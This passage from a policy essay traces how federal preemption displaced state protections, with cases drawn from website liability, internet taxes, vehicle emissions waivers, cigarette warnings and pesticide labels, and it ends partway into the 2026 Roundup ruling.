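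### Websites and their users' posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) displaced state law on defamation and many other injuries. In 1995 a New York court had held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because Prodigy screened what users wrote. A service that screened nothing had escaped liability four years earlier, so companies had a legal incentive not to screen posts. In response, Congress barred courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post and overrode any inconsistent state law.

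People harmed by anonymous strangers lost the most. In April 1995 someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. At worst, he received an abusive call about every two minutes. He told AOL, and later sued it for taking too long to remove the posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the suit even though AOL knew about the posts. Zeran could still sue the person who wrote them, but nobody had identified that person.

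The court had good reason to worry about liability that begins when a company receives a complaint. A company that hosts millions of posts can't investigate every complaint, so it would be safer to delete whatever anyone objects to, including true statements about powerful people. Section 230 protected a great deal of speech, and it benefited users as well as companies.

But Congress could have protected speech without leaving people like Zeran with nothing. Section 230 does not cover copyright, and in 1998 Congress created a detailed procedure for copyright owners that protects websites if they remove infringing material after a notice. The procedure has a problem with false complaints, but it shows that Congress could write a rule between full immunity and full liability within two years when an organized industry needed one. Congress did not add an exception to Section 230 for victims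 of sex trafficking until 2018. It took until 2025 to pass a federal law requiring platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and platforms had until May 2026 to comply.

Courts have narrowed the gap a little by distinguishing what users post from what the company builds. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed because it concerned the app's design. The court in the peanut farmers' case had similarly distinguished a pesticide's label from its design.

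### A temporary ban on internet taxes

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is the closest precedent for the proposed AI moratorium. For three years, it barred states and cities from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. States that already taxed access could continue. Congress also set up a commission to recommend a lasting policy before the pause ended, but its members could not reach the two-thirds majority needed for formal recommendations.

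Congress renewed the ban anyway, in 2001, 2004 and 2007. When the last extension ran out in 2014, Congress attached short renewals to spending bills. In 2016 it made the ban permanent, without the policy that the original three-year pause was supposed to produce. The exception for states with older taxes ended in 2020.

The ban did little harm compared with the other cases. Households paid less for internet access, states had to raise the money elsewhere or spend less, and nobody lost a claim for an injury. A tax is also easy to define, so the ban did not affect unrelated areas of law as ERISA did. The episode is still evidence against expecting an expiry date to force Congress to write a rule. The companies that benefited wanted each renewal, the states that lost revenue could not stop it, and legislators could vote for it as a tax cut.

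### Vehicle greenhouse gases

The dispute behind Nash's theory of null preemption has returned in a more serious form. Under the Clean Air Act, only California may set its own emission standards for new vehicles. It needs a waiver from the EPA to do so, and other states may then copy its standards. According to Land Line's *Federal court upholds California's ability to set stricter vehicle-emission standards*, California asked for a waiver to limit greenhouse gases in 2005, the EPA refused in 2008, and the Obama administration reversed that decision a year later.

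During most of that period, the EPA had no greenhouse gas standards. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. In 2009 the EPA found that these gases threaten public health and welfare, a conclusion known as the endangerment finding, and it adopted standards starting with 2012 models. The gap closed about five years after California's request because the Court ruled against the EPA and voters then elected a president who wanted to regulate.

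The current administration has moved against both the state and the federal standards. According to a timeline from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the EPA sent three California waivers to Congress in February 2025 for repeal under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple Senate majority cancel recent agency rules. One waiver covered California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, which states with about 30% of the US market had joined. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian both concluded that the waivers were not rules, so the act did not apply. The Senate voted to repeal them anyway, and President Donald Trump signed the repeals on June 12, 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day.

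EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the 2009 finding in February 2026 and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks. The agency concluded that the relevant section of the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also called the standards futile. Butzel Long's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) reports that, in the EPA's modeling, eliminating all greenhouse gases from US vehicles would change the global temperature by only 0.037°C by 2100.

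The EPA nevertheless maintains that states may not fill the gap. It argues that the preemption clause covers "any standard relating to the control of emissions" from new vehicles, and that the act still applies to cars for other pollutants. When the agency first proposed this, Engels, Kranz and Mergen (2025) objected in *EPA's proposed Endangerment Finding rescission* that the EPA had not explained why state efforts should stay preempted if the act gives it no power over greenhouse gases.

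The EPA has a stronger case for preemption than the FCC had with net neutrality, because Congress wrote the clause that displaces state law. The words "any standard" are broad, and they apply to the vehicle rather than the pollutant. But if "air pollution" in one section excludes gases that harm people only by warming the planet, a state can argue that "emissions" in a nearby section excludes them too. It would be odd for Congress to reserve a power for the federal government without granting it that power.

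The Justice Department has added to this tension by suing to block New York and Vermont laws that make oil and gas companies pay for climate damage. It argued that the Clean Air Act's "comprehensive program" for pollutants, including greenhouse gases, displaced the state laws, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Endangerment Finding Aftermath*. Georgetown Law's *After EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding* predicts that the repeal will help plaintiffs argue that federal regulation no longer occupies the field. The Supreme Court is now considering whether federal law bars Colorado communities from seeking compensation for climate damage under state law. If the EPA's position on state rules and the industry's position on lawsuits both win, people would lack a legal remedy for climate damage as well as rules to limit it.

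The regulatory gap is not yet complete, because some of California's older greenhouse gas standards rest on waivers that Congress has not repealed. In June 2026, the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including one from 2009. Repealing them would effectively end greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in California and the states that follow it. On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to undo the submission for now. She accused the EPA of asking her to "engage in Orwellian doublethink" by telling Congress the waivers were rules while ignoring the consequences of that label, according to Shepardson (2026) in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*. California's challenge to the 2025 repeals was still pending at that point. A challenge by 24 states to the loss of the endangerment finding was still pending on November 19, according to Jones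 (2026) in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*.

Federal fuel economy standards also remain, and they limit carbon dioxide indirectly, since a car that burns less fuel emits less. But in December 2025 the administration proposed cutting the 2031 target from about 50 miles per gallon to 34.5. Congress had already reduced the penalty for missing the targets to zero, which makes the standards a nearly pure example of an unchecked-rule gap. The Justice Department has also sued California, arguing that the fuel economy statute preempts the state's carbon dioxide limits.

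Carmakers save money on testing and on electric models that they might have struggled to sell, and some buyers will pay less for a new car. But companies have not gained much certainty. Some manufacturers asked the EPA to determine that the standards were inappropriate as well as unauthorized, so that a later administration could not simply restore them. The agency removed the standards without making that determination.

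### Why some gaps closed faster

The time between the loss of state protection and the first substantial repair varied widely:

| State protection displaced | Gap opened | First substantial repair | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for wrongly denied health benefits | 1987 | Independent review of denials, 2010 | 23 |
| Rules on airfare advertising | 1992 | Federal full-price rule, 2012 | 20 |
| Claims against websites over users' posts | 1996 | Sex-trafficking exception, 2018 | 22 |
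| Labels for genetically modified food | 2016 | Compulsory federal label, 2022 | 5.5 |
| California's greenhouse gas limits | 2005 | Waiver, 2009 | 4 |

Five cases can't establish a rate, and the length of a gap depends on the starting date chosen. The health plan gap would be 36 years long if it were counted from the passage of ERISA. But Congress did not have to pass another law to close either of the two short gaps. The food statute already required the Department of Agriculture to write a label, and the EPA already had the power to grant California's waiver.

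An agency that already has the power to fill a gap may still be slow to use it. The Department of Transportation could at any time have required airlines to advertise full prices, but nothing forced it to act. Having to get a new law from Congress is worse, because the companies that benefit from the gap need only prevent a vote, while the people it hurts, such as workers whose insurers deny their claims under ERISA plans, often learn about it only after they are harmed.

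Broad wording also helped the gaps grow. ERISA, the airline law and the vehicle emissions clause all use some form of "relate to", and a judge can connect almost anything to a health plan or an airfare by following enough steps. Dedeaux lost 13 years after ERISA passed, and Texas lost 14 years after the airline law passed. The internet tax ban has stayed close to its original subject because it names the taxes it forbids.

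Vehicle greenhouse gases could now move from the fast group to the slow one. The Congressional Review Act bars an agency from reissuing a canceled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. If the 2025 repeals survive in court, a future EPA could not grant the same waivers again on its own, as it did in 2009. If the courts also accept the EPA's reading of its powers, a future president would need Congress to restore federal limits under the same section.

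## Cigarette warnings, 1965 to 2026

Congress replaced state law on cigarette warnings with a federal rule. The rule required a label weaker than the one regulators had proposed, and American packs still carry wording that Congress chose in 1984.

### How a mild label displaced stronger ones

In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General concluded that cigarettes were hazardous enough to call for action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, issued a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases." Several states moved to regulate labels and advertising too.

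Congress passed the labeling act in 1965, before the FTC began enforcing its rule. The act put "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health" on packs but required no warning in advertisements. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the Supreme Court described the act as adopting half of the FTC's rule. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* reports that earlier proposals had named cancer, heart disease and death, and attributes the softer wording to industry pressure.

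The act's preemption clause barred any requirement for another "statement relating to smoking and health" on a pack. A companion clause barred any requirement for such a statement in advertisements for properly labeled cigarettes. Both clauses applied to federal agencies as well as states, and the strongest rule they blocked was federal.

The advertising provisions were due to expire in July 1969. As the date approached, the FTC revived its proposal, the FCC considered taking cigarette commercials off the air, and the California Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising in print and broadcasting. Congress responded with the 1969 act, which changed the warning from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous" and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. The act also rewrote the clause on advertising so that states could impose "no requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health"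 on the advertising or promotion of properly labeled cigarettes.

The 1965 clause had stopped governments from requiring specific warning text. The new clause stopped states from imposing almost any health-based duty on cigarette advertising, but it no longer bound the FTC, which extended the warning to print advertisements in 1972. The Senate's bill would have preempted any state "statute or regulation", but the committee that reconciled the two chambers' bills broadened this to "State law", which includes common law.

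Cigarette companies had good reasons to accept a federal label. *Compromise or Capitulation?* describes preemption as a concession made to pass the 1965 law, and argues that it blocked local controls on advertising for decades. The label also helped companies in court, because they could tell a jury that the smoker had been warned.

*Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, a history based on internal industry documents, shows the bargaining more directly for snuff and chewing tobacco. Massachusetts passed a law in 1985 requiring snuff to carry a warning that it "can be addictive and can cause mouth cancer." By January 1986, 26 states had passed warning laws. The manufacturers' trade group then negotiated for a federal warning that it preferred and that would override the states' versions. The law Congress passed in 1986 barred other state warnings but expressly preserved injury suits,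 so the manufacturers evidently wanted a single national label even without protection from lawsuits.

Cigarette companies may not have seen the 1965 or 1969 clause as protection from lawsuits at the time. They had been defending suits by smokers since the 1950s, but the U.S. Supreme Court noted that *Cipollone*, filed in 1983, appeared to be the first in which they raised the clause as a defense.

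### Which claims survived *Cipollone*

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Lower courts had held that federal law barred any claim based on advertising after 1965, so the jury considered mainly what the companies had done before then. It found that Liggett had failed to warn her and had broken promises about safety that it made in its advertisements, but it rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims. It awarded her husband $400,000 for the broken promises and her estate nothing, because it found her 80% responsible for her injuries, having smoked despite a known danger.

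In 1992 the Supreme Court reviewed the claims. Seven justices agreed that the 1965 clause covered only rules made by legislatures and agencies, not lawsuits. Justice Stevens and three colleagues thought the 1969 clause barred some claims, three other justices thought it barred none, and two thought it barred all of them. Stevens's position therefore decided each claim. The Court voted six to three to bar failure-to-warn claims about advertising and seven to two to allow fraud claims.

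Stevens looked at the legal duty behind each claim. If the duty was a state requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health, and it concerned advertising or promotion, the claim failed.

| Claim about conduct after the 1969 act | Result | Stevens's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements needed more or clearer warnings | Barred | State law would be adding a warning requirement |
| Advertisements neutralized the federal warning | Barred | Banning reassurance is the reverse side of requiring a warning |
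| The company tested or researched its product carelessly | Survived | The duty does not concern advertising |
| The company broke an express promise about its product | Survived | The company imposed the duty on itself |
| The company lied about an important fact | Survived | The duty not to deceive is not specific to smoking |
| The company hid facts that it had to disclose outside advertising | Survived | The duty does not concern advertising |
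| Companies conspired to deceive the public | Survived | The duty not to conspire to commit fraud is also general |

The companies conceded that the clause did not generally protect them from claims that they should have used a demonstrably safer design.

Justice Harry Blackmun, who would have let every claim proceed, pointed out that failure-to-warn claims also rest on a general duty to tell customers about known risks. Justice Scalia made the opposite complaint, that a lie about the health effects of cigarettes is plainly a matter of smoking and health. Both were right that Stevens described the two duties at different levels of generality. Stevens more or less admitted this, writing that his ambition was "not theoretical elegance" but a fair understanding of what Congress wanted. His compromise was practical, because companies could rely on the federal label as a sufficient warning but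 could still be sued for lying.

The surviving claims are harder to win, because a smoker who alleges fraud must usually prove that he relied on a false statement. In August 2026, R.J. Reynolds asked a Florida appeals court to overturn a $34.5 million verdict over the death of a 38-year-old smoker, arguing that his widow never showed he had relied on the company's statements, according to Law360's *RJR Urges Fla. Appeals Court To Toss $34M Smoker Verdict*.

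The loss of warning claims also mattered more over time. Rose Cipollone had smoked for 27 years before the 1969 act, so the new clause didn't cover much of the advertising she saw. Someone who started smoking at 16 in 1969 would now be 73, and almost everyone younger has seen only advertising that the clause covers. Courts later applied *Cipollone*'s reading of "requirement" to pesticides and medical devices.

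### The 1998 settlement and the limits on state advertising rules

Starting with Mississippi in 1994, state governments sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers, largely through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. These suits avoided the finding that had left Rose Cipollone's estate with nothing, because it was harder for a tobacco company to tell a jury that a state had chosen to take the risk than that a smoker had. The states relied heavily on claims of fraud, conspiracy, and violations of consumer-protection and antitrust law, so they mostly avoided arguing that advertisements should have carried better warnings.

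Four states settled separately. In November 1998 the other 46 reached a joint agreement with the major manufacturers, which promised to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards, cartoon characters and most branded merchandise. *Cipollone* contributed to this result, as did leaked company documents, which had badly damaged the industry's defense, and Liggett's early settlement. If Scalia's reading of the 1969 clause had prevailed, the companies would have had a strong argument for dismissing the deception claims.

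The settlement gave the states advertising limits that they probably could not have imposed by law. A company that promises to take down its billboards has itself accepted that duty, much as it does when it makes an express promise to a customer.

The litigation also made internal company documents public. The 1998 settlements and a later federal racketeering judgment require companies to publish those they produced in smoking and health lawsuits, as *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* explains, although they still withhold some as privileged or confidential. Historians of the industry, including those who studied the snuff warnings, therefore depend partly on lawsuits that preemption did not stop.

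In January 1999 the Massachusetts attorney general issued rules that went further than the settlement. They banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, and required indoor advertisements in shops near them to be at least five feet above the floor. In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held by a 5–4 vote that the 1969 clause preempted these rules for cigarettes. The state had argued that it was regulating where advertisements appeared, not what they said about health. The majority replied that the clause did not make that distinction, and that the state's concern about children seeing the advertisements was closely tied to concern about smoking and health.

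Preemption may have made little difference to the outcome, though. Massachusetts had applied the same limits to cigars and smokeless tobacco, which the cigarette clause did not cover, and the Court struck those down under the First Amendment. The outdoor ban covered so much of the state's big cities that in some areas it nearly eliminated truthful advertising to adults. The Court would very likely have struck down the cigarette limits for the same reason.

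After the ruling, states could still ban sales to minors, require stores to keep cigarettes behind the counter, and apply the same general zoning rules to cigarette advertisements as to other advertisements.

### "Light" cigarettes and the federal tar test

For decades the tar and nicotine figures in cigarette advertising came from a machine that drew a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute and weighed what it collected. In 1966 the FTC told companies it would not object to factual statements of the results. In 1970 it proposed to require the figures, but suspended that plan when the leading manufacturers volunteered to publish them.

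People smoke differently from the machine. "Light" cigarettes have small ventilation holes that dilute the smoke with air, and smokers often cover the holes with their fingers or lips. They also take bigger or more frequent puffs. If the holes halve the tar in each puff but the smoker draws in twice as much smoke, he gets the same tar as before, while the machine measures only half that amount.

Maine smokers of Marlboro Lights and Cambridge Lights sued under their state's deceptive-practices law, alleging that the manufacturer, Philip Morris, and its parent company, Altria, had known this all along. They sought compensation for the deception, not for illness. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the suit proceed. The majority held that the 1969 clause did not apply to Maine's law because the law forbade deception in general and did not mention smoking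 or health.

Altria also argued that the lawsuit conflicted with FTC policy. The majority answered that the FTC had never required the figures or approved the word "light". It added that an agency's failure to act against a practice is not approval of it, as the Court had held in the propeller-guard case. The FTC had acted against some misuses of the figures, objecting in 1995 to an advertisement that claimed ten packs of Carlton delivered less tar than one pack of other brands.

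But the FTC did not withdraw its 1966 guidance until November 2008, a few weeks before the ruling, citing a scientific consensus that the test was badly flawed. The Supreme Court noted that the FTC's inaction stemmed partly from Philip Morris's failure to disclose studies of what smokers of light cigarettes actually inhaled. A lawsuit could have forced the company to hand over those studies.

Justice Thomas, in dissent, would have barred the suit. He argued that a verdict for the smokers would require the companies to describe the health effects of light cigarettes in a particular way, and that lower courts had found Stevens's test nearly unworkable. His rule would have been easier to apply, but it would have left mostly the FTC to police such claims, and the FTC had abandoned its own guidance only after 42 years.

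### What Congress gave back in 2009

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. It banned "light", "low" and "mild" as descriptions unless the FDA approves them. It also loosened the preemption clause under which Massachusetts had lost, so states and cities may now restrict the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising and promotion for health reasons, but not the content.

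Two cities tested the new boundary. Providence, Rhode Island, banned discount coupons and multi-pack offers, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban in 2013. New York City required shops to post graphic pictures of the effects of smoking wherever they sold cigarettes. Another appeals court struck down that rule in 2012 because it affected the content of cigarette promotion.

So the states regained power over discounts and giveaways, which can matter a good deal because price affects how much people smoke. They gained less power over billboards, because the First Amendment problem in the Massachusetts case remained. They gained none over the wording on the pack, because the 2009 act let the FDA require additional or different statements there but still barred states from requiring their own.

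### The label that has not changed

By 1981 the FTC had concluded that the pack warning was outdated, abstract and so familiar that people no longer noticed it, as *Young Adults' Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels* recounts. In 1984 Congress replaced it with four rotating warnings on the side of the pack. One lists lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema, and the others concern pregnancy, the benefits of quitting and carbon monoxide. None mentions addiction, although Massachusetts put an addiction warning on snuff in 1985.

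The 2009 act ordered nine new warnings, beginning with "Cigarettes are addictive." It required the warnings to include color pictures of the harm from smoking and to cover the top half of the front and back of each pack. But the new warnings do not take effect until 15 months after the FDA issues regulations that supply the pictures, so any successful challenge to the pictures also delays the text.

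The FDA's first rule, in 2011, paired a picture with each of Congress's nine warnings. A federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in 2012 under the First Amendment, because the FDA had not shown that the pictures would directly reduce smoking. The agency did not propose another rule until 2019. The final version, issued in March 2020, kept only two of Congress's warnings and added nine of the FDA's own. According to FDA's *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements*, these cover lesser-known risks, such as bladder cancer, cataracts and type 2 diabetes. This time the FDA said its purpose was to improve public understanding, which is easier to prove than a drop in smoking.

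A Texas judge struck down the second rule on First Amendment grounds in December 2022. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed that decision in March 2024, finding the warnings "both factual and uncontroversial". The companies then challenged the rule under administrative law. In January 2025 the Texas judge postponed the rule, and that August a judge in Georgia set it aside because the FDA had failed to disclose important data while writing it.

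On August 18, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas postponement in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*. Judge Don Willett reasoned that the FDA probably had no power to require eleven warnings because Congress had listed nine. The FDA's 2011 rule had the right number but no successful First Amendment defense. The agency won on the First Amendment in 2024, but that rule required eleven warnings. A third rule that used Congress's nine might survive, at least in that court, although the FDA would have to start again.

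Cigarette packs do not have to carry graphic warnings in 2026, and the older Surgeon General's warnings probably remain in force, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026). The wording of those older warnings dates from 1984 and has been on packs for about 41 years.

Companies won this delay with arguments about free speech and agency procedure, not preemption. A state that ordered similar pictures would have faced the same First Amendment objection. But preemption prevented any state from trying, even with a short text warning about addiction, which would have been much easier to defend.

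### Do pictures work better than words?

Graphic warnings clearly affect what smokers think, but the evidence that they make people quit is much weaker. *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels* sums up the American trials, in which graphic warnings made smokers like their cigarettes less and think more about quitting. The warnings also increased attempts to quit and the number of people who had stopped after four weeks, but not the number who had stopped after three months.

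The four-week result comes from a trial that Noel Brewer and colleagues published in 2016. They put either pictures or the standard text warnings on the packs of 2,149 smokers. About 40% of the picture group tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had gone at least a week without smoking. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs* reports one of the longer trials, which followed smokers for three months.

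These trials probably miss part of the effect. A smoker in a trial still sees ordinary packs everywhere else, and a trial on current smokers can't show whether pictures would stop teenagers from starting. More than 120 countries require graphic warnings, but they usually introduced them nationwide and often alongside other measures, so their effect is hard to isolate. In 2012 *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* reviewed the research and found too little evidence to say how much warning labels reduce smoking. It found no studies of their effect on smoking initiation.

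Estimates of how much picture warnings reduce smoking across the whole population differ by a factor of more than 30. When the FDA defended its 2011 rule, it compared smoking trends in the United States with those in Canada, which had adopted picture warnings in 2001. It estimated that they would cut the American smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, which it could not distinguish from zero. *Cigarette Graphic Warning Labels and Smoking Prevalence in Canada* (Huang, Chaloupka and Fong, 2014) reanalyzed the comparison and put the effect in Canada at 2.9 to 4.7 percentage points. The true effect is probably above the FDA's figure, but the estimates vary too much with the method to support a confident count of the lives lost to the delay.

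### Smoking fell sharply anyway

According to federal health surveys, about 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 11% did in the early 2020s. Smoking fell this far while the preemption clause was in force and the country had some of the weakest pack warnings in the rich world, which makes it harder to argue that the clause did serious damage.

The clause did not restrict the states' most powerful tools. According to a Senate report on the 1969 act, it would "in no way affect" state power over cigarette taxes, sales to minors or smoking in public buildings. The evidence for taxes is much stronger than the evidence for any label change. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in price cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%. At that rate, a $1 tax increase on a $5 pack would reduce consumption by about 8%, if companies passed all of it on to smokers.

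Smoke-free laws came more slowly, partly because some states blocked local rules that federal law did not preempt. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* notes that at the end of 2001 no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law, yet some had barred local governments from adopting rules stricter than the state's.

The decline in smoking is good evidence that a narrow preemption clause does limited harm when states keep other effective tools. It is weaker evidence that the clause was harmless, because taxes would have worked just as well alongside better warnings. The lawsuits also contributed to the decline. Manufacturers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack when they signed the 1998 settlement to end claims that the 1969 clause mostly did not preempt, and the increase worked much like a tax.

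The reply also leaves out compensation. Cigarette taxes discourage smoking, but they don't compensate a smoker with lung cancer whose only good legal claim was that the advertisements should have carried a clearer warning.

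## Pesticide labels, 1972 to 2026

Congress wrote the cigarette warning itself, so nobody else could update it. For pesticides, it gave the job to the EPA, which approves each label and can require changes at any time. Preemption should do much less harm here if the agency examines the questions that lawsuits would otherwise have raised. The EPA has studied some of those questions repeatedly but stopped examining others in 1979.

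### How the EPA approves a label

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) of 1947 at first mainly required companies to register and label their pesticides, and the secretary of agriculture could not ultimately refuse to register one. Congress rewrote the act in 1972 and put the new EPA in charge. To sell a pesticide, a company now sends the agency its formula, safety data and a proposed label. The EPA must conclude that the product will not generally cause unreasonable harm to people or the environment, and that the label complies with the act.

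A pesticide is "misbranded" if its label contains a false or misleading statement or lacks a warning necessary to protect health. The act defines that protection by weighing a pesticide's risks against its economic and social benefits, so a small risk does not automatically require a warning. Once the EPA approves a label, the company must use it and needs permission for most changes. Selling a misbranded pesticide is illegal even if the EPA has registered it.

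FIFRA's preemption clause, headed "Uniformity", stops states from imposing requirements on a pesticide's label or package that go beyond the federal ones or differ from them. In 1971, an industry witness told Congress that some states might want the word "flammable" and others "inflammable", and that they might also disagree about the color of the letters.

The clause covers only labels and packaging. States may restrict or ban a pesticide that the EPA has registered, and in 1991 the Supreme Court unanimously let a small town require permits for aerial spraying. States may also punish violations of the federal labeling rules under their own laws. A state that believes Roundup causes cancer can therefore ban it but can't require a cancer warning on its label.

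Letting states ban a pesticide but not require their own warnings on its label fits the aim of uniform labels, since a company that loses one state's market can still ship the same bottle to the other 49. But it seems backwards, because a ban is far more drastic than a warning. A state whose farmers depend on a product is unlikely to ban it merely because it wants users to know about a risk.

### Nobody checked whether pesticides worked

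FIFRA originally required the EPA to check whether pesticides worked as labeled. In the 1970s the agency told Congress that this work took staff away from studying dangers to health and the environment. In 1978 Congress let the EPA waive the requirement, and the agency issued a general waiver in 1979.

The decision was sensible because a farmer can see whether the weeds died, but not whether a chemical will cause cancer in twenty years. The EPA kept checking products whose results users could not judge, such as disinfectants meant to kill dangerous germs and products for controlling animals that spread disease. Manufacturers of other products still had to test them and keep the data in case the agency asked for it.

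The EPA also expected farmers to sue. In 1982 it said that manufacturers knew they were "potentially subject to damage suits" if their products failed. State tort law was supposed to replace part of the oversight that the agency had given up.

For about a decade, claims challenging a pesticide label could proceed. After *Cipollone* in 1992, courts began applying its reading of "requirement" to pesticide labels. By May 2004, nine federal appeals courts and eighteen state supreme courts had held that FIFRA barred such claims, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*.

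Some of these courts misunderstood what the EPA reviewed. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by cotton growers who said a pesticide had damaged their crop even though they had followed the label. The court reasoned that awarding damages would interfere with the agency's "rigorous label-approval process". The EPA described that case in a 1996 notice and explained that it did not review crop damage or effectiveness when it approved labels for agricultural pesticides.

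The notice did not settle the legal question. As the Justice Department later argued, the preemption clause covers "any requirements" for labels, even on subjects the EPA has not studied. Congress had reduced the agency's workload in 1978 without giving the states more power over labels. If a company's label had to meet different standards for effectiveness in fifty states, the company would lose the uniformity that Congress had promised.

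That was a reasonable reading of the words, but for up to thirteen years, depending on the state, it left farmers in most of the country with an unchecked rule and no remedy for the same injury. Texas's highest court allowed crop-damage suits in 2002, and farmers elsewhere could sometimes sue over sales claims that went beyond the label.

### The peanut farmers of west Texas

A dispute over a weedkiller called Strongarm closed the gap. The EPA conditionally registered Strongarm in March 2000, about eight weeks before Texas farmers usually plant peanuts. Its label recommended it "in all areas where peanuts are grown". Twenty-nine farmers used it on soil with a pH of 7.2 or higher, which is slightly alkaline and typical of western Texas. They alleged that it stunted their peanuts and failed to control weeds, and that its maker, Dow, knew or should have known this would happen.

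Dow sent experts to inspect the fields. Before the 2001 season, the EPA approved a new label for Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico that told farmers not to use Strongarm on such soil. This correction required no jury verdict, but it did not help farmers who had already lost their crops in 2000.

When the farmers gave notice that they would sue, Dow sued first and asked the court to rule that FIFRA barred their claims. Dow also relied on a paragraph on the label that limited any recovery to the purchase price. In a hypothetical case, if a farmer spends $20 an acre on weedkiller for 500 acres and loses $400 an acre in peanuts, a refund would cover $10,000 of his $200,000 loss. The trial court rejected some of the farmers' claims because of such disclaimers, so preemption was not their only obstacle.

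The federal government had changed sides by then. In 1999 it had told two courts that FIFRA did not bar suits for pesticide damage. In 2004 the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that its earlier position was wrong and that the farmers should lose, even if the EPA had never reviewed the claims on the label.

The Court disagreed in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005). It held that the clause preempts a state rule only if the rule is a requirement for labeling or packaging and adds to or differs from the federal requirements. The clause therefore does not preempt claims about design, careless testing, a broken written promise or a sales agent's spoken statements.

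Fraud and failure-to-warn claims do concern the label, so they survive only if the state duty parallels the federal one. The Court called this the "parallel requirements" reading of the clause. The two duties need not use the same words. If Texas law treated a statement as fraudulent when it was not false or misleading under FIFRA, FIFRA would preempt Texas law to the extent of that difference. A company can ask the judge to explain the federal standard to the jury, so that the company is not held liable under state law for a label that complies with FIFRA.

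Dow warned that juries would create a "crazy-quilt" of labeling rules. The justices replied that farmers and other users had been suing pesticide makers since before 1947, and that nobody had shown them evidence of such chaos. The absence of reported chaos is fairly good evidence against Dow's warning, because the suits had continued for decades under a federal law that already banned misleading labels. Even Justices Thomas and Scalia, who thought the majority had allowed some claims too readily, agreed that states could provide a remedy for violations of the federal standard.

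The Court left the lower court to decide whether the farmers' fraud and warning claims passed the test and whether Texas law matched FIFRA. But it removed the general barrier to such suits, so the EPA's plan to leave product performance largely to the market and the courts could work again.

### The Roundup verdict

The EPA had stopped evaluating whether pesticides work, the question at issue in the efficacy cases, but it has evaluated many times whether glyphosate, the weedkilling chemical long used in Roundup, causes cancer. The EPA first registered glyphosate in 1974. In 1985 it classified the chemical as a possible human carcinogen because of tumors in mice, but it reversed that judgment in 1991. It re-registered glyphosate without a cancer warning in 1993 and has repeatedly found since then that the chemical is unlikely to cause cancer.

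John Durnell, the longtime Roundup user in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, had non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. He sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019, and a jury later awarded him $1.25 million because the label had not warned him about cancer. Missouri's appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that state law and FIFRA both require adequate warnings. Most courts that had considered the question in other Roundup cases agreed, though one federal appeals court did not.

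On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the Missouri decision 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that the label the EPA approves is a federal requirement because companies must use it. A Missouri rule requiring a cancer warning would add to that label, so FIFRA preempted the rule.

Kavanaugh relied heavily on *Riegel*, in which the Court had held that the FDA's full review of a medical device imposes federal requirements on that device. The medical device law's preemption clause is nearly identical to the pesticide law's. If an approved device is protected from different state requirements, he wrote, an approved pesticide label must be too. Durnell's lawyer had tried to distinguish the two agencies at oral argument, saying the FDA gets "a lot more rigorous, upfront data" than the EPA, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer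 warning lawsuit* (2026).

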